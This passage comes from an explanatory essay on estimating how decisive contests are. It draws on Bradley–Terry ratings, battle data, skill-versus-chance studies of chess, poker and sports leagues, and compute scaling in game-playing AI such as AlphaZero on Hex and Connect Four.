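where $n_{ij}$ is the number of games between i and j. Player A gets 5/(4/2 + 4/2) = 1.25, B gets 1 and C gets 0.75. Repeating the step with the new numbers, and rescaling so that B stays at 1, leads to 1.41, 1 and 0.71. With these strengths A should win 2.34 games against B and 2.66 against C, which adds up to the 5 that A did win.

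No set of strengths fits these results exactly, because A did better against B than against C although B beat C. If A and C had never met, strengths of 9, 3 and 1 would fit exactly and give A a 90% chance against C. That forecast depends entirely on the assumption that A's odds against C equal A's odds against B times B's odds against C.

The calculation fails unless, for every way of splitting the players into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. If two clubs never play each other, their players' strengths have no common scale. If the clubs meet but one wins every game, the likelihood keeps rising as the winning club's strengths increase, so there is no best estimate. A single undefeated player causes the same problem.

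A prior, which is a probability distribution over strengths chosen before seeing any results, solves the problem. Jerdee and Newman mostly use a bell curve for the logarithm of strength, but they also discuss a logistic prior, which has the same effect as giving each player one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an opponent of strength 1. A newcomer who beats such an opponent 10 times out of 10 then has a record of 11–1, so the estimated strength is 11 and the estimated chance of beating that opponent is 92%, not 100%. FIDE's two imaginary draws for newcomers have a similar effect. The prior hardly matters when each player has hundreds of games, but with five games it can affect the estimate more than the results do.

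### Results fix only the product of steepness and gap

A player who wins 76% of games has log-odds of 1.15. That could mean a 200-point lead with a steepness k of 0.00576 per point, or a 100-point lead with twice that k. Halving every gap and doubling k leaves every win probability unchanged, so you can't distinguish the two from results, however many games you have. You have to fix either k or the scale of the gaps by convention.

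Elo systems fix the steepness, k. On the 400-point scale, k is 0.00576 for chess, table tennis and coin-tossing alike, so differences in decisiveness appear in the spread of the ratings. Accurate ratings for coin-tossers would all be equal. If ratings in a game have a standard deviation of 100 points, two players picked at random are typically about 141 points apart, and the better one scores 69% at that gap. If the standard deviation is 300 points, the typical gap is 424 points and the better player scores 92%.

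Jerdee and Newman instead fix the spread of the scores and let the slope vary, so a more decisive contest has a larger slope. Either way, the estimate depends on the players as well as the game. Jerdee and Newman point out that a world-class chess tournament would look shallow by this measure because everyone in it is strong, even though chess as a whole has many levels of skill.

A measured input, such as dollars or soldiers, removes the ambiguity. Its units don't depend on the results, so m has a definite value on that scale. If you have a Bradley–Terry strength and a budget for every team, you can plot log strength against log budget, and the slope is m. If doubling the budget goes with a strength 1.41 times as large, m is 0.5.

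### Estimates from battles

Few studies have fitted contest functions to anything other than games. Hwang's study fits them to two sets of battles. It includes separate constants for particular armies, and for particular wars in the older set, to allow for differences in fighting quality.

| | European wars, 17th century | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Battles | 315 | 188 |
| Input | Number of soldiers | Combat power |
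| m, with standard error | 0.70 (0.12) | 3.42 (0.68) |
| 95% interval for m | 0.47 to 0.94 | 2.09 to 4.75 |
| Chance with 20% more input | 53% | 65% |
| Chance with twice the input | 62% | 91% |
| Results the fitted curve gets right | 68% | 84% |

The chances in the table are for armies of equal quality. For the older battles, Hwang also fitted the difference form and the combined formula given earlier, in which the exponent a is 1 for the difference form and 0 for the ratio form. The log-likelihood was −188.2 for the ratio form and −200.8 for the difference form, so the results are about 300,000 times as probable under the ratio form. Hwang's estimate for the combined formula corresponds to a = −0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.55 to 0.30. The interval includes the ratio form and excludes the difference form.

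The two values of m are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't mean that war became five times as decisive in three centuries. The older data count soldiers, while the Second World War data give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, a composite measure from Dupuy's work. A measure that captures more of what wins battles leaves less to chance, so m comes out higher.

Hwang's comparison also exaggerates the difference. For the Second World War, it puts the gain from 10,000 extra men at 245 percentage points, which is impossible. The calculation appears to leave out the factor of ¼ in the slope at equal inputs. With it, the slope implies a gain of 61 points, and following the curve itself from 14,000 to 24,000 men gives 36.

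The low m for the seventeenth century conflicts with Hirshleifer's view that extra forces help most in war when the sides are nearly equal, because at m = 0.70 each added soldier raises the win probability by less than the one before. The Second World War estimate fits his view better, since at m = 3.42 the win probability rises fastest when a side's input is 84% of the enemy's.

A second study points to a low m for battles since 1600. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports results by Rotte and Schmidt, who used a large set of battles coded by military historians for the Dupuy organisation. On average, the attacker had 2.16 times the defender's numbers. Around that level, each increase of 1 in this ratio raised the attacker's chance of success by about 5 percentage points. With odds not far from even, this corresponds to an m of about 0.5.

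Better leadership was worth 45 points in the same study, and better morale 27. These figures are probably too high, because the historians who scored leadership and morale knew who had won. Reiter and Stam defended the scores by arguing that such a bias would produce very strong correlations with victory, and they found few significant ones. But six of Rotte and Schmidt's nine factors are significant, and the 45-point effect of leadership is very strong.

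Pooling battles from different centuries is also a problem because m may have changed along with weapons and tactics. Rotte and Schmidt split the years since 1600 into seven periods, while another author whom Jia and Skaperdas cite uses two, with the break at 1800. Fitting m separately for each period can account for such changes, but it leaves fewer battles for each estimate.

For disputes between countries, the measure of relative strength may be too poor to support any estimate of decisiveness. *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power* summarises work by Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel, who found in 2019 that the standard ratio of national capabilities predicts the outcomes of military disputes no better than random guesses. They used machine learning to build a better predictor from the same data sources, so the problem was how the standard ratio combines the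 data.

Errors in the input generally pull the estimate of m towards zero. If the errors in the recorded log ratio vary as much as the true log ratio does, the estimate is roughly half what it should be. A worse problem than noise arises when the contest itself affects the input. For example, researchers have used casualties to stand in for the resources that each side devoted to a civil war, but casualties also depend on how the fighting went.

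### Effort chosen in response to the rival

A regression treats inputs as randomly assigned, but contestants choose them. In the ratio form, two sides that value the prize equally put in equal amounts in equilibrium, even if one is much more skilful. The data would then show a ratio of 1 in every contest and contain no information about m. In other cases the estimate is biased. If a coach saves the best players for strong opponents, effort is highest in the hardest games, and the estimate of m is too low.

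Effort also changes during a contest. An army that is winning easily may hold back reserves, and one that has lost half its men usually retreats. Jia and Skaperdas expect these changes to distort results more in small engagements than in large battles. When Jia fitted contest functions to professional basketball, he dropped every game in which a team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then send in their substitutes. He also dropped games after 31 March, when some teams already knew their final standing.

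Deleting such contests doesn't help with effort that the sides chose beforehand. One remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes a side's input but has no other connection to the result. For instance, a campaign might receive less money because a donor's business failed for reasons unrelated to the election. The analyst estimates m only from the variation in input that the instrument produces. An instrument also corrects for errors in measuring the input, as long as it is unrelated to those errors. Good instruments are rare because most things that affect a side's budget also affect its chances in other ways.

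The other remedy is to include the choice of effort in the model. In the simplest case, with two identical sides and m no greater than 2, each side in theory spends mV/4 on a prize worth V. If both spend 25 on a prize of 100, you can infer that m is 1 without knowing who won. *Structural Analysis of Tullock Contests* (Huang and He, 2021) develops a method of this general kind for unequal sides with private costs and applies it to elections to the US House of Representatives. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Contests with Uncertainty* (Shakhgildyan, 2023) does not assume a particular distribution of luck.

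These methods depend on the assumption that contestants choose their effort well. Participants in the experiment by Cason and colleagues typically spent more than the theory predicted, so estimating m from their spending would give too high a value.

### Quality that nobody recorded

Suppose an army with twice the men also tends to have better officers, and the officers alone double its odds. If the true m is 1, the larger army's odds are 2 × 2, or 4 to 1, and the regression estimate is m = 2. A general who used that estimate to predict the benefit of recruiting more men would expect twice the true gain in log-odds.

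Hwang's separate constants for each army are the usual remedy. They account for any quality that stays the same from one battle to the next, but not for a temporary advantage such as a brilliant commander who serves for one campaign. The estimate of m then comes from battles in which the same army had different troop numbers. The cleanest data come from the same two opponents meeting repeatedly with different inputs.

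Unrecorded quality distorts the estimate of m even when it is unrelated to the input. Suppose m is 2 and one side has twice the input, but hidden quality adds 1.5 to its log-odds in half of the contests and subtracts 1.5 in the other half. That side wins 95% of the first group and 47% of the second, or 71% overall, so the regression estimate of m is 1.3. A forecaster who won't know the sides' quality in the next contest should use 1.3, while one who will know it should use 2.

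### Contests that never took place

Mismatched opponents often avoid each other. Jerdee and Newman suggest that uneven games are less rewarding for players and spectators, an outnumbered army retreats, and a defendant with a hopeless case settles. The remaining contests are mostly close, which leaves m very uncertain. As explained above, estimating m takes about 13 times as many contests at a 20% lead as at a two-to-one lead.

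The weaker side's decision whether to fight can also bias the estimate. Suppose one army is twice the size of the other and m = 2. Half the time, the smaller army holds a hill that cancels its disadvantage, so it fights and wins 50% of those battles. The rest of the time, it has no hill and would lose 80% of battles, so it withdraws. The records contain only battles in which the smaller army held a hill. The larger army won half of these, so the regression estimate of m is 0.

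If you count the withdrawals as victories for the larger army, its win rate is 75%. That is the right figure for predicting who ends up holding the ground, but it is too high for a battle that neither side could avoid, which the larger army would win 65% of the time.

Estimating that figure requires contests that nobody could decline, such as league fixtures, tournaments with a random draw, or surprise attacks. Without them, the estimate of m applies only to gaps as large as those in the data, between sides that have chosen to fight.

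## Compare how decisive games and sports turn out to be

Match results determine the product of a game's steepness and the skill gaps between its players, so you can compare that product across games. A convenient measure is the log-odds that the stronger player wins a typical random pairing, in which the two players' ratings differ by about 1.41 standard deviations.

### Chess, skat and poker on one scale

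Courts and lawmakers often class a game as gambling if it depends "predominantly" on chance. In *Measuring skill and chance in games*, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) tried to quantify that word. They started every player at a rating of 0 and applied the ordinary Elo update to the results in date order. For each game, they chose the K that brought expected scores closest to actual ones. Their measure of skill is the standard deviation of ratings among players with at least 25 matches.

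In a game of pure chance, past results don't predict future ones, so the best K is close to zero and ratings hardly move. When Duersch and colleagues replaced every result in three of their data sets with a coin toss, the spread of ratings among regular players fell below 0.6 points.

The chess data are 4.25 million games from the ChessBase archive, played at normal time limits between 2000 and 2016. The poker data are 191,704 online two-player tournaments of Texas Hold'em with a $3.50 entry fee, each of which ends when one player has all the chips. The data for Skat, a German card game for three, are 28,262 online matches. The table adds the log-odds and the better player's chance for a typical random pairing.

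| Game | Spread of ratings | Log-odds, typical pairing | Better player's chance, typical pairing | 99th percentile player against 1st percentile player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (online) | 279 | 2.27 | 91% | 99.9% |
| Tennis | 219 | 1.78 | 86% | 99.7% |
| Chess | 172 | 1.40 | 80% | 99% |
| Chess with half the results tossed | 45 | 0.37 | 59% | 79% |
| Skat | 29 | 0.24 | 56% | 70% |
| Backgammon | 25 | 0.20 | 55% | 69% |
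| Poker | 23 | 0.19 | 55% | 67% |

The fourth row is the benchmark for "predominantly". Duersch and colleagues replaced a random half of the chess results with coin tosses, which could also come up as draws, and rated everyone again. The spread of ratings fell by about three-quarters, because tossing a coin for half of the games cuts a favourite's log-odds by more than half. A 76% favourite becomes a 63% favourite, and the log-odds fall from 1.15 to 0.53. A 99% favourite becomes a 74.5% favourite, and the log-odds fall from 4.6 to 1.1.

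Skat, backgammon and poker all fall below the benchmark. To get a spread of ratings as narrow as poker's, the researchers had to replace the results of about three in four chess games with coin flips. When they started from an artificial game that the better player always wins, they had to replace about 85% of the results.

The comparison matches only the width of the ratings, and many different curves have the same width, so it doesn't mean that a coin toss settles three poker matches in four. If coin tosses decided three-quarters of chess games, nobody could win more than 62.5% of the time. Poker may have no such ceiling, because a curve that is shallow everywhere also produces a narrow spread.

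Whether a game counts as one of skill or chance also depends on how long a match lasts. German courts treat poker as a game of chance and skat as a game of skill, a distinction that goes back to a 1906 ruling, according to Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020). But Duersch and colleagues note that the courts mean tournament skat of at least 36 rounds, while the online matches had between 3 and 12. By the square-root rule, going from 12 rounds to 36 would multiply the spread by about 1.7, from 29 points to 51, which is above the benchmark. *Beyond Chance* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) likewise points out that whether skill dominates in poker depends on how many hands count as one game.

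Duersch and colleagues explain that professionals can make a living from poker, even if it is mostly chance, by playing a great many matches and looking for weak opponents. The average skill gap between paired players was 1.32 standard deviations in poker and 0.66 in chess, compared with the 1.13 expected from random pairing. The poker gap is still only 30 rating points, which gives the better player a 54% chance of winning and an average profit of about 30 cents per $3.50 match before the site's fee.

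### Faster poker is less decisive

*Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker* (Lambrecht, 2020) applied the same method to five kinds of two-player tournament on one site. In Omaha, players get four private cards instead of the two in Texas Hold'em. In the "hyper-turbo" format, they start with 500 chips instead of 1,500 and have less time for each decision.

| Format | Entry fee | Spread of ratings | 99th percentile player against 1st percentile player |
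|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, regular | $3.50 | 28.6 | 69% |
| Texas Hold'em, regular | $3.50 | 22.9 | 67% |
| Omaha, hyper-turbo | $3.50 | 6.7 | 55% |
| Texas Hold'em, hyper-turbo | $3.50 | 5.4 | 54% |
| Texas Hold'em, hyper-turbo | $60 | 4.8 | 54% |

Speed matters far more than the choice of game. In both games, the regular format has a little over four times the spread of the fast one. Lambrecht could not tell how much of this comes from the smaller stacks and how much from the time pressure, but a simple model gives a rough idea. If the better player's small average gain per hand and the size of the luck per hand are the same in both formats, the log-odds of taking all the chips are proportional to the starting stack, so tripling the stack would triple the spread. The modest remainder could come from time pressure and differences between the players who choose each format.

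The difference between the games is less certain, because only 153 regulars played regular Omaha, compared with 1,883 in regular Texas Hold'em. However, the hyper-turbo results, which come from thousands of regulars, show a difference in the same direction. Lambrecht suggests that the extra private cards make Omaha more complex. The spread is slightly lower at $60, probably because people who risk that much tend to be experienced and closer in skill.

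The method also understates the spread in noisy games, because ratings move slowly toward their true values. The best K for regular Texas Hold'em was 4.9, so one match between equals corrects only about 0.7% of the error in a rating. The median regular player played 49 matches, enough to move a rating about 29% of the way from 0 to its true value. The best K for chess was 57, so a chess rating gets halfway in about eight games.

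Counting only players with at least 100 matches raises the spread by 34% in poker and 43% in skat, but by only 10% in chess. Some of the increase may come from more committed players being better. The order of the games barely changes, and poker still has about half the spread of chess with half its games decided by coin toss, even though that version of chess has the same problem. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact spreads.

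### Luck share and depth

Jerdee and Newman separate two ways in which a contest can be unpredictable. If d is the gap between two players' scores, measured so that a typical pair is 1 apart, the chance that the better player wins is

$$p=\frac{\alpha}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

Here α is the luck share, and β, called the depth of competition, corresponds to k in the difference form. A depth of 1 means the skill gap between a typical pair of players is large enough for the better one to win 73% of the time when α is zero. A depth of 2 means the typical pair is two such gaps apart.

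They fitted the formula to six sports and games: 23,477 Scrabble tournament matches, 10,002 National Basketball Association (NBA) games, 29,397 tennis matches on the men's professional tour, 7,208 men's international soccer matches, 7,007 chess games from the website lichess, and 1,951 tournament matches of the video game Super Smash Bros. Melee.

| Contest | Depth | Luck share | Depth with no luck share | Better side's chance, typical pairing |
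|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 65% |
| Basketball | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 70% |
| Online chess | 1.17 | 0.07 | 1.04 | 74% |
| Tennis | 1.44 | 0.04 | 1.34 | 79% |
| International soccer | 1.73 | 0.04 | 1.58 | 83% |
| Super Smash Bros. | 1.77 | 0.07 | 1.55 | 82% |

The last column uses the depth that Jerdee and Newman estimated when they refitted the model with the luck share fixed at zero. Refitting is necessary because the estimates of depth and luck share depend on each other. For basketball, the original depth of 1.01 gives 70% with the original luck share of 0.13, the same as the refitted curve, but 73% without it, which is too high.

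The evidence for luck in sports and games looks weak, despite the luck shares in the table. A luck share can't be negative, so averaging over its plausible values gives a positive number even if the true share is zero. For the sports and games, Jerdee and Newman could not generally rule out zero. When they fitted the model to four-fifths of the matches and predicted the rest, the version without a luck share did about as well as the full one in sports and games.

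The two basketball curves differ only in mismatches. At three times the typical gap, the curve with a luck share gives the favourite an 89% chance of winning, and the curve without one gives 92%. Only about one in 370 random pairings is that uneven.

Jerdee and Newman found clear luck shares outside sport. In dominance contests among 30 captive mice, they estimated a depth of 26 and a luck share of 0.25, so even a far superior mouse loses about one encounter in eight. When the model leaves out luck, the estimated depth drops to 2.1, and the mice look about as evenly matched as athletes. Including a luck share can therefore greatly change the estimated depth when the sides are very unequal.

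A sport with a luck share near zero still involves luck, because the logistic curve already accounts for bad days, deflections and refereeing errors.

### Why soccer comes out deeper than chess

Soccer is more decisive than chess, even though a match has only two or three goals. Much of the difference comes from who plays whom. International soccer includes every national side from Brazil to San Marino, and qualifying draws spread the strong teams among the weak ones. Chess sites usually match players of similar strength.

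A chain of opponents can still link weak players to strong ones, but only if there are enough games. Jerdee and Newman kept a random 5% of lichess's most active players and only the games they played against each other, which left about 15 games per player. With so few games, the fit probably underestimates the skill gaps between players.

Duersch and colleagues warn that their own spreads would shrink in the same way if good and bad players never met.

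Jerdee and Newman removed every draw, which widens the difference because it makes a contest look more decisive. Draws made up 10% to 30% of the matches in their chess and soccer data. The grandmaster rated 2800 has an expected score of 64% against a player rated 2700, but wins 76% of the games that have a winner. Soccer has many more draws than fast online chess, so removing them probably inflates soccer's depth more.

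The ChessBase games give a log-odds figure of 1.40 for a typical pairing, which is much closer to soccer's 1.58 than lichess's 1.04 is. The ChessBase figure is this high even though Duersch and colleagues counted draws as half a win, which lowers it. A fair ranking of chess and soccer would need fields of equal breadth and the same rule for draws.

### How often the better team wins in four leagues

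*How often does the best team win* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) compares North America's four main professional leagues: Major League Baseball (MLB), the National Hockey League (NHL), the National Football League (NFL) and the National Basketball Association (NBA). It uses betting odds from 2006 to 2016 instead of results, because a game's odds contain much more information than its result.

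Suppose a bookmaker's prices imply chances of 55.9% for the Chicago Cubs and 46.1% for the Arizona Diamondbacks. These add up to 102% because the bookmaker takes a margin, so dividing each by 1.02 gives 54.8% and 45.2%. Lopez and colleagues checked probabilities adjusted this way against results and found no sign of bias in any league.

The model sets the home team's log-odds of winning each game equal to the difference between the two teams' strengths, plus the home team's advantage and some variation from game to game. Team strengths can drift from week to week and between seasons.

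| League | Spread of team strength, in log-odds | Log-odds, typical pairing | Better team's chance, median pairing at a neutral ground | Home team's chance against an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLB | 0.18 | 0.26 | 56% | 54% |
| NHL | 0.25 | 0.35 | 57% | 55.5% |
| NFL | 0.56 | 0.79 | 64% | 59% |
| NBA | 0.66 | 0.93 | 67% | 62% |

The fourth column isn't directly comparable with the chances in the earlier tables. Half of all random pairings have a gap smaller than about two-thirds of the typical gap, so the median game is more even than one played at the typical gap. At a gap of 0.93, the better NBA team would win 72% of the time.

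Home advantage is sizable in these leagues. In baseball, it adds 0.16 to the home team's log-odds of winning, almost as much as one standard deviation of team strength. When the better team plays at home, its chance of winning is between 68% and 84% in the middle half of NBA games, compared with 57% to 63% in baseball.

Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues (2012), in *Randomness in Competitions*, reached a similar ranking from game results alone. They rebuilt the league standings for each day and counted how often the lower-placed team won. In about 163,000 baseball games over a century, that team won 44% of the time. The rate was 41% in hockey and about 37% in football and basketball. Early in a season, the standings often place the weaker team higher, which inflates these rates, especially in football, where a season has only 16 games.

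Comparing leagues by the spread of their win percentages can mislead, because chance alone produces a wider spread over a shorter season. The standard deviation of win percentages was 0.21 in the NFL and 0.084 in baseball. If every game were a coin toss, it would still be 0.125 over 16 games, but only 0.04 over 162.

Lopez and colleagues calculated that baseball's play-offs would need 16 teams and series of about 75 games to reward the best teams as reliably as the NBA's best-of-seven series do. The square-root rule gives a similar answer of 92 games, about 13 times as many as in an NBA series, because team strengths are 3.6 times as spread out in the NBA as in baseball.

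### What comes from the game and what from the players

Basketball offers the best check on the methods because two studies cover the same league with different data. Betting odds from 2006 to 2016 give log-odds of 0.93 for a typical pairing, and results from 2015 to 2022 give 0.83. Omitting home advantage slightly flattens Jerdee and Newman's curve, as any unrecorded advantage flattens a curve.

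Tennis shows how much the choice of players can matter. Duersch and colleagues included every level of men's professional tennis from 1968 to 2017, and the spread they found gives log-odds of 1.78. Jerdee and Newman used only the main tour from 2010 to 2019 and got 1.34. The first figure is a third higher, although the rules are the same. A difference of that size or smaller between two games could easily come from the choice of players.

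The sevenfold difference between chess and poker is much too large for that. The comparison between poker formats also suggests that the game itself matters, because the site, the entry fee and the cards are the same and only the chips and the clock differ. Baseball and basketball fall in between. Basketball has many more scores per game, which averages out luck, but the leagues also differ in how they spread talent. Lopez and colleagues note that weak NBA teams are further from average than strong ones, possibly because some teams lose on purpose to get a better draft pick.

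Chess can look like a game of chance when the players are close in skill. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 50 points, the better player in a typical pairing has an expected score of 60%, about the same as in the half-tossed version. Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Ludometrics*, accept this and define luck as the counterpart of how much skill varies within a given population. By that definition, the amount of luck in chess depends on who is playing.

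### What you can borrow for another contest

If you know only that one side's skill is a standard deviation above its rival's, measured among the competitors in its field, it is safest to estimate its chance of winning as a range. That lead gives a 53% chance of winning in poker, 55% in baseball, 66% in basketball, 73% in chess, 78% in tennis and 83% in online Go. Picking one of these games as a model requires a reason, such as a similar number of scoring events or a similarly broad field.

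These spreads don't give you m, because they involve no measured input, but they can limit it. If budgets are unrelated to a team's other qualities, the part of strength that comes from money can't vary more than strength as a whole, so

$$m\le\frac{\text{standard deviation of log strength}}{\text{standard deviation of log budget}}$$

If the standard deviation of log budget is 0.3 in both baseball and basketball, m is at most 0.6 in baseball and 2.2 in basketball. On neutral ground, a team with 20% more money than its opponent would then win at most 53% of its games in baseball and 60% in basketball. If rich teams also have better coaches, the same limit applies to the regression estimate of m, but the effect of money alone is smaller than that estimate.

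You can leave out the luck share when skill gaps are moderate, but it matters when a forecast depends on an overwhelming favourite. The estimates for sports range from 0.04 to 0.13, which would cap the favourite's win probability at between 93.5% and 98%. These estimates are too uncertain to establish the exact cap, so a forecast above about 95% needs evidence from equally lopsided contests.

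## Convert a compute lead into odds in game-playing AI

Sports results can put an upper limit on m but can't measure it, because nobody records how much went into making a tennis player. For game-playing programs, researchers can measure the input as compute, the amount of calculation behind a program, usually counted in arithmetic operations. They can also vary compute while keeping the rules and the software the same.

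### The conversion rule

Suppose a program gains S Elo points each time its compute grows tenfold. Its rating is then S × log₁₀C plus a constant, where C is its compute. When two such programs meet, the constant cancels out, and the Elo formula gives

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=10^{\,S\log_{10}(C_1/C_2)/400}=\left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{S/400}$$

This is the ratio form with m = S/400. Neumann and Gros (2022) derive the rule in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* and point out that it had obscured some earlier results. Ratings plotted against the logarithm of compute form a straight line, which makes it easy to miss that strength is growing as a power of compute.

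Engine testers often report the gain per doubling of compute instead. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so m is the gain per doubling divided by 120. A program that gains 60 points per doubling has an m of 0.5.

The rule gives a single m only where the gain per doubling of compute is constant. If the gain shrinks as compute grows, m shrinks too, and you need the value for the range of compute the two programs use.

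### Hex, the first clean measurement

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. There are no draws, and a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In AlphaZero, a neural network plays against itself, searches ahead to improve its moves, and learns from the improved moves.

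Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of these models during training and played them against one another, 1,024 games per pair. To anchor the ratings, he played the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, and set perfect play at zero Elo. For each amount of training compute, he took the highest rating that any model reached. The resulting curve is flat while the models play no better than at random, rises in a straight line, and flattens again at perfect play. On the rising part, a single slope of about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute fits all seven board sizes.

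That makes m 500/400, or 1.25. A program with twice its opponent's training compute has odds of 2^1.25, or 2.38 to 1, so it wins 70% of the time. With ten times the compute, it wins 95% of the time.

Jones puts the chance of winning with twice the compute at roughly 2/3, which corresponds to m = 1 and a slope of 400. The rounding makes little difference for a doubling, but for a hundredfold lead it lowers the odds from 316 to 1 at m = 1.25 to 100 to 1 at m = 1.

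He noted that this figure closely resembles the result of a toy contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have compute and the highest number wins. This best-of-many-draws contest always gives m = 1. He suggested that each program might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, with the win going to whoever picks the better one, but he called the match serendipity for now. The measured slope is a reason to doubt this explanation, because doubling the compute would have to provide 2.4 times as many draws instead of twice as many. In other games, m is below 1 and further from it.

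### Training compute against playing compute

A program also uses compute while it plays, to search ahead before each move. Jones varied the size of this search on the 9×9 board and found that a program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth of the playing compute for the same playing strength. This trade-off holds until the search is down to a single position.

He had expected playing compute to be much cheaper than that. On reflection, he thought it can substitute for training because a search during play has to deal only with the current position, while training has to prepare for every position that might come up.

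A program with a tenth of its rival's training compute could draw level by searching 15 times as much on every move. A tenfold increase in training compute is worth 500 points, and the base-10 logarithm of 15 is 1.18, so a tenfold increase in playing compute should be worth about 500/1.18, or 425 points. That makes m about 1.06 for playing compute. If both relationships hold, the log-odds from the two leads add up, so a program with twice the training compute and twice the playing compute has odds of 2 to the power 2.31 (the sum of the two values of m), or about 5 to 1.

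### Connect Four and Pentago

In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright board and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero models on both games, repeating each run six times from different random starting points, and rated 1,326 Connect Four models and 714 Pentago models.

In both Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength grew as a power of training compute, with exponent m = 0.55. An agent trained with twice its opponent's compute therefore wins about 59% of the time, a much smaller advantage than in Hex. For network size (the number of adjustable parameters), the exponents were 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so a network twice as large as its opponent wins about 65% of the time.

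The exponents for network size are higher than those for compute because they apply when training does not limit any network's strength, and a larger network needs more compute to train. Neumann and Gros found that the best network size for a given compute budget grows as compute to the power 0.62 or 0.63, which is 0.55 divided by 0.88 or 0.87. So a team with twice the compute should train a network about 1.54 times as large, which multiplies its strength by 1.54 to the power 0.88, or about 1.46, the same as 2 to the power 0.55. A forecaster comparing two networks by size needs to know whether both had enough training before using the higher exponent.

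Neumann and Gros say it is unclear why m is more than twice as large in Hex. The cause could be the games or the networks, since Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros only made theirs wider. They also kept most of the default settings and warn that tuning could change the exponents.

The way the matches are run also affects the result. Two programs that always chose their best move would play the same game every time, so Neumann and Gros made the choice slightly random. In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they varied the amount of randomness and found that the exponent for network size changed with it.

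### Games in which larger networks get worse

The 2024 paper adds two more games, Oware and Checkers. Strength follows a power of network size up to a certain size, beyond which it abruptly starts to fall. The larger networks had not reached perfect play, since Oware models with different training settings achieved higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros trace the reversal to how Oware and Checkers end. Both games remove pieces until few are left, so many different matches end in the same few positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. In Oware, the larger networks got better at predicting results from these easy final positions but worse at the openings, which matter far more. The largest network learned the early positions but forgot them later in training.

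The explanation is plausible but not settled. Removing the late positions from the training data doesn't fix the problem, and the pattern is harder to see in Checkers.

A developer who notices the reversal can keep the smaller network. The strongest program that a developer can build with a given amount of compute therefore never gets worse as compute grows, so in practice the curve for compute would flatten rather than fall. However, it is risky to assume that a rival with more compute has used it well.

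### Chess and Go

The longest record comes from chess programs that played humans and one another. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the ratings of 31 such programs from 1957 to 2019 with the compute they used during play. Tenfold more compute was associated with 242 more Elo points (standard error 16), which makes m about 0.61. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had planned on 200 points per tenfold increase, or m = 0.5.

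Thompson and colleagues report that compute explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, and they attribute only the other 12% to things such as better algorithms. The regression doesn't support that split, because newer programs had better algorithms as well as faster hardware, and a regression on compute alone attributes the effects of both to compute.

A test that kept the software fixed suggests that the distortion is modest. The LessWrong forum post *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tests Stockfish 3, a 2013 version of the free chess engine, with eight times the compute, roughly the gain in affordable processors by 2021. The engine gained 189 points, which is 63 per doubling and an m of 0.52. But it needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13 from 2021. Software improvements added more strength than hardware improvements over those eight years, so a program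 with eight times its opponent's compute could still be more likely to lose.

For Go, Thompson and colleagues report 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, based on 104 programs since 1990, though compute explains only 49% of the variation. They inferred each program's rank from its human opponents and handicap stones, then used the European Go Federation's conversion from ranks to ratings. If that conversion uses the usual 100 points per rank, the result is not in Elo points. Under the federation's current formula, 246 of its points are worth about 140 Elo points near 10 kyu and 260 near 1 dan, so m would be between 0.35 and 0.65.

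Modern chess engines gain less from each doubling. According to rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, Stockfish 14 gained 37 points when its thinking time rose from one second per move to two, then 35, 15 and 27 points for the next three doublings. Komodo Dragon 2.5, a commercial engine, gained 55, 47, 44 and 34. The site calls these ratings imaginary because each engine played against itself, and the LessWrong post warns that such tests inflate the gains.

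*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) shows the same slowdown over a wider range. Braun trained an AlphaZero-style program for 2.5 days on eight graphics cards, at a rental cost of $43.20, then tested it against Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search. Going from 100 to 1,000 searches per move added 469 points, going to 10,000 added another 189, and going to 100,000 added only 137. Over that range, m falls from 1.17 to 0.34. The exact figures are uncertain because each match had only 100 games, and because the last two steps also involved searching several lines at once, which is faster but can reduce the quality of the search.

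How you count compute can matter as much as the amount. Braun also trained a network to imitate one 13 times larger. If you count only the networks' arithmetic, the smaller one could run 850 searches for every 64 by the larger one, and at that ratio the two were statistically level. On real hardware, the smaller network was fast enough for only 186 searches and was 166 points weaker, which gives it an expected score of 28%.

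### The exponents together

| Game | What one side has more of | Elo points per tenfold | m | Expected score with twice as much | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training compute | 500 | 1.25 | 70% | Jones |
| Hex | Playing compute, from the exchange rate | 425 | 1.06 | 68% | Jones |
| Connect Four | Training compute | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | Neumann and Gros |
| Pentago | Training compute | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | Neumann and Gros |
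| Connect Four | Network size | 352 | 0.88 | 65% | Neumann and Gros |
| Pentago | Network size | 348 | 0.87 | 65% | Neumann and Gros |
| Chess, 1957–2019 | Playing compute | 242 | 0.61 | 60% | Thompson and colleagues |
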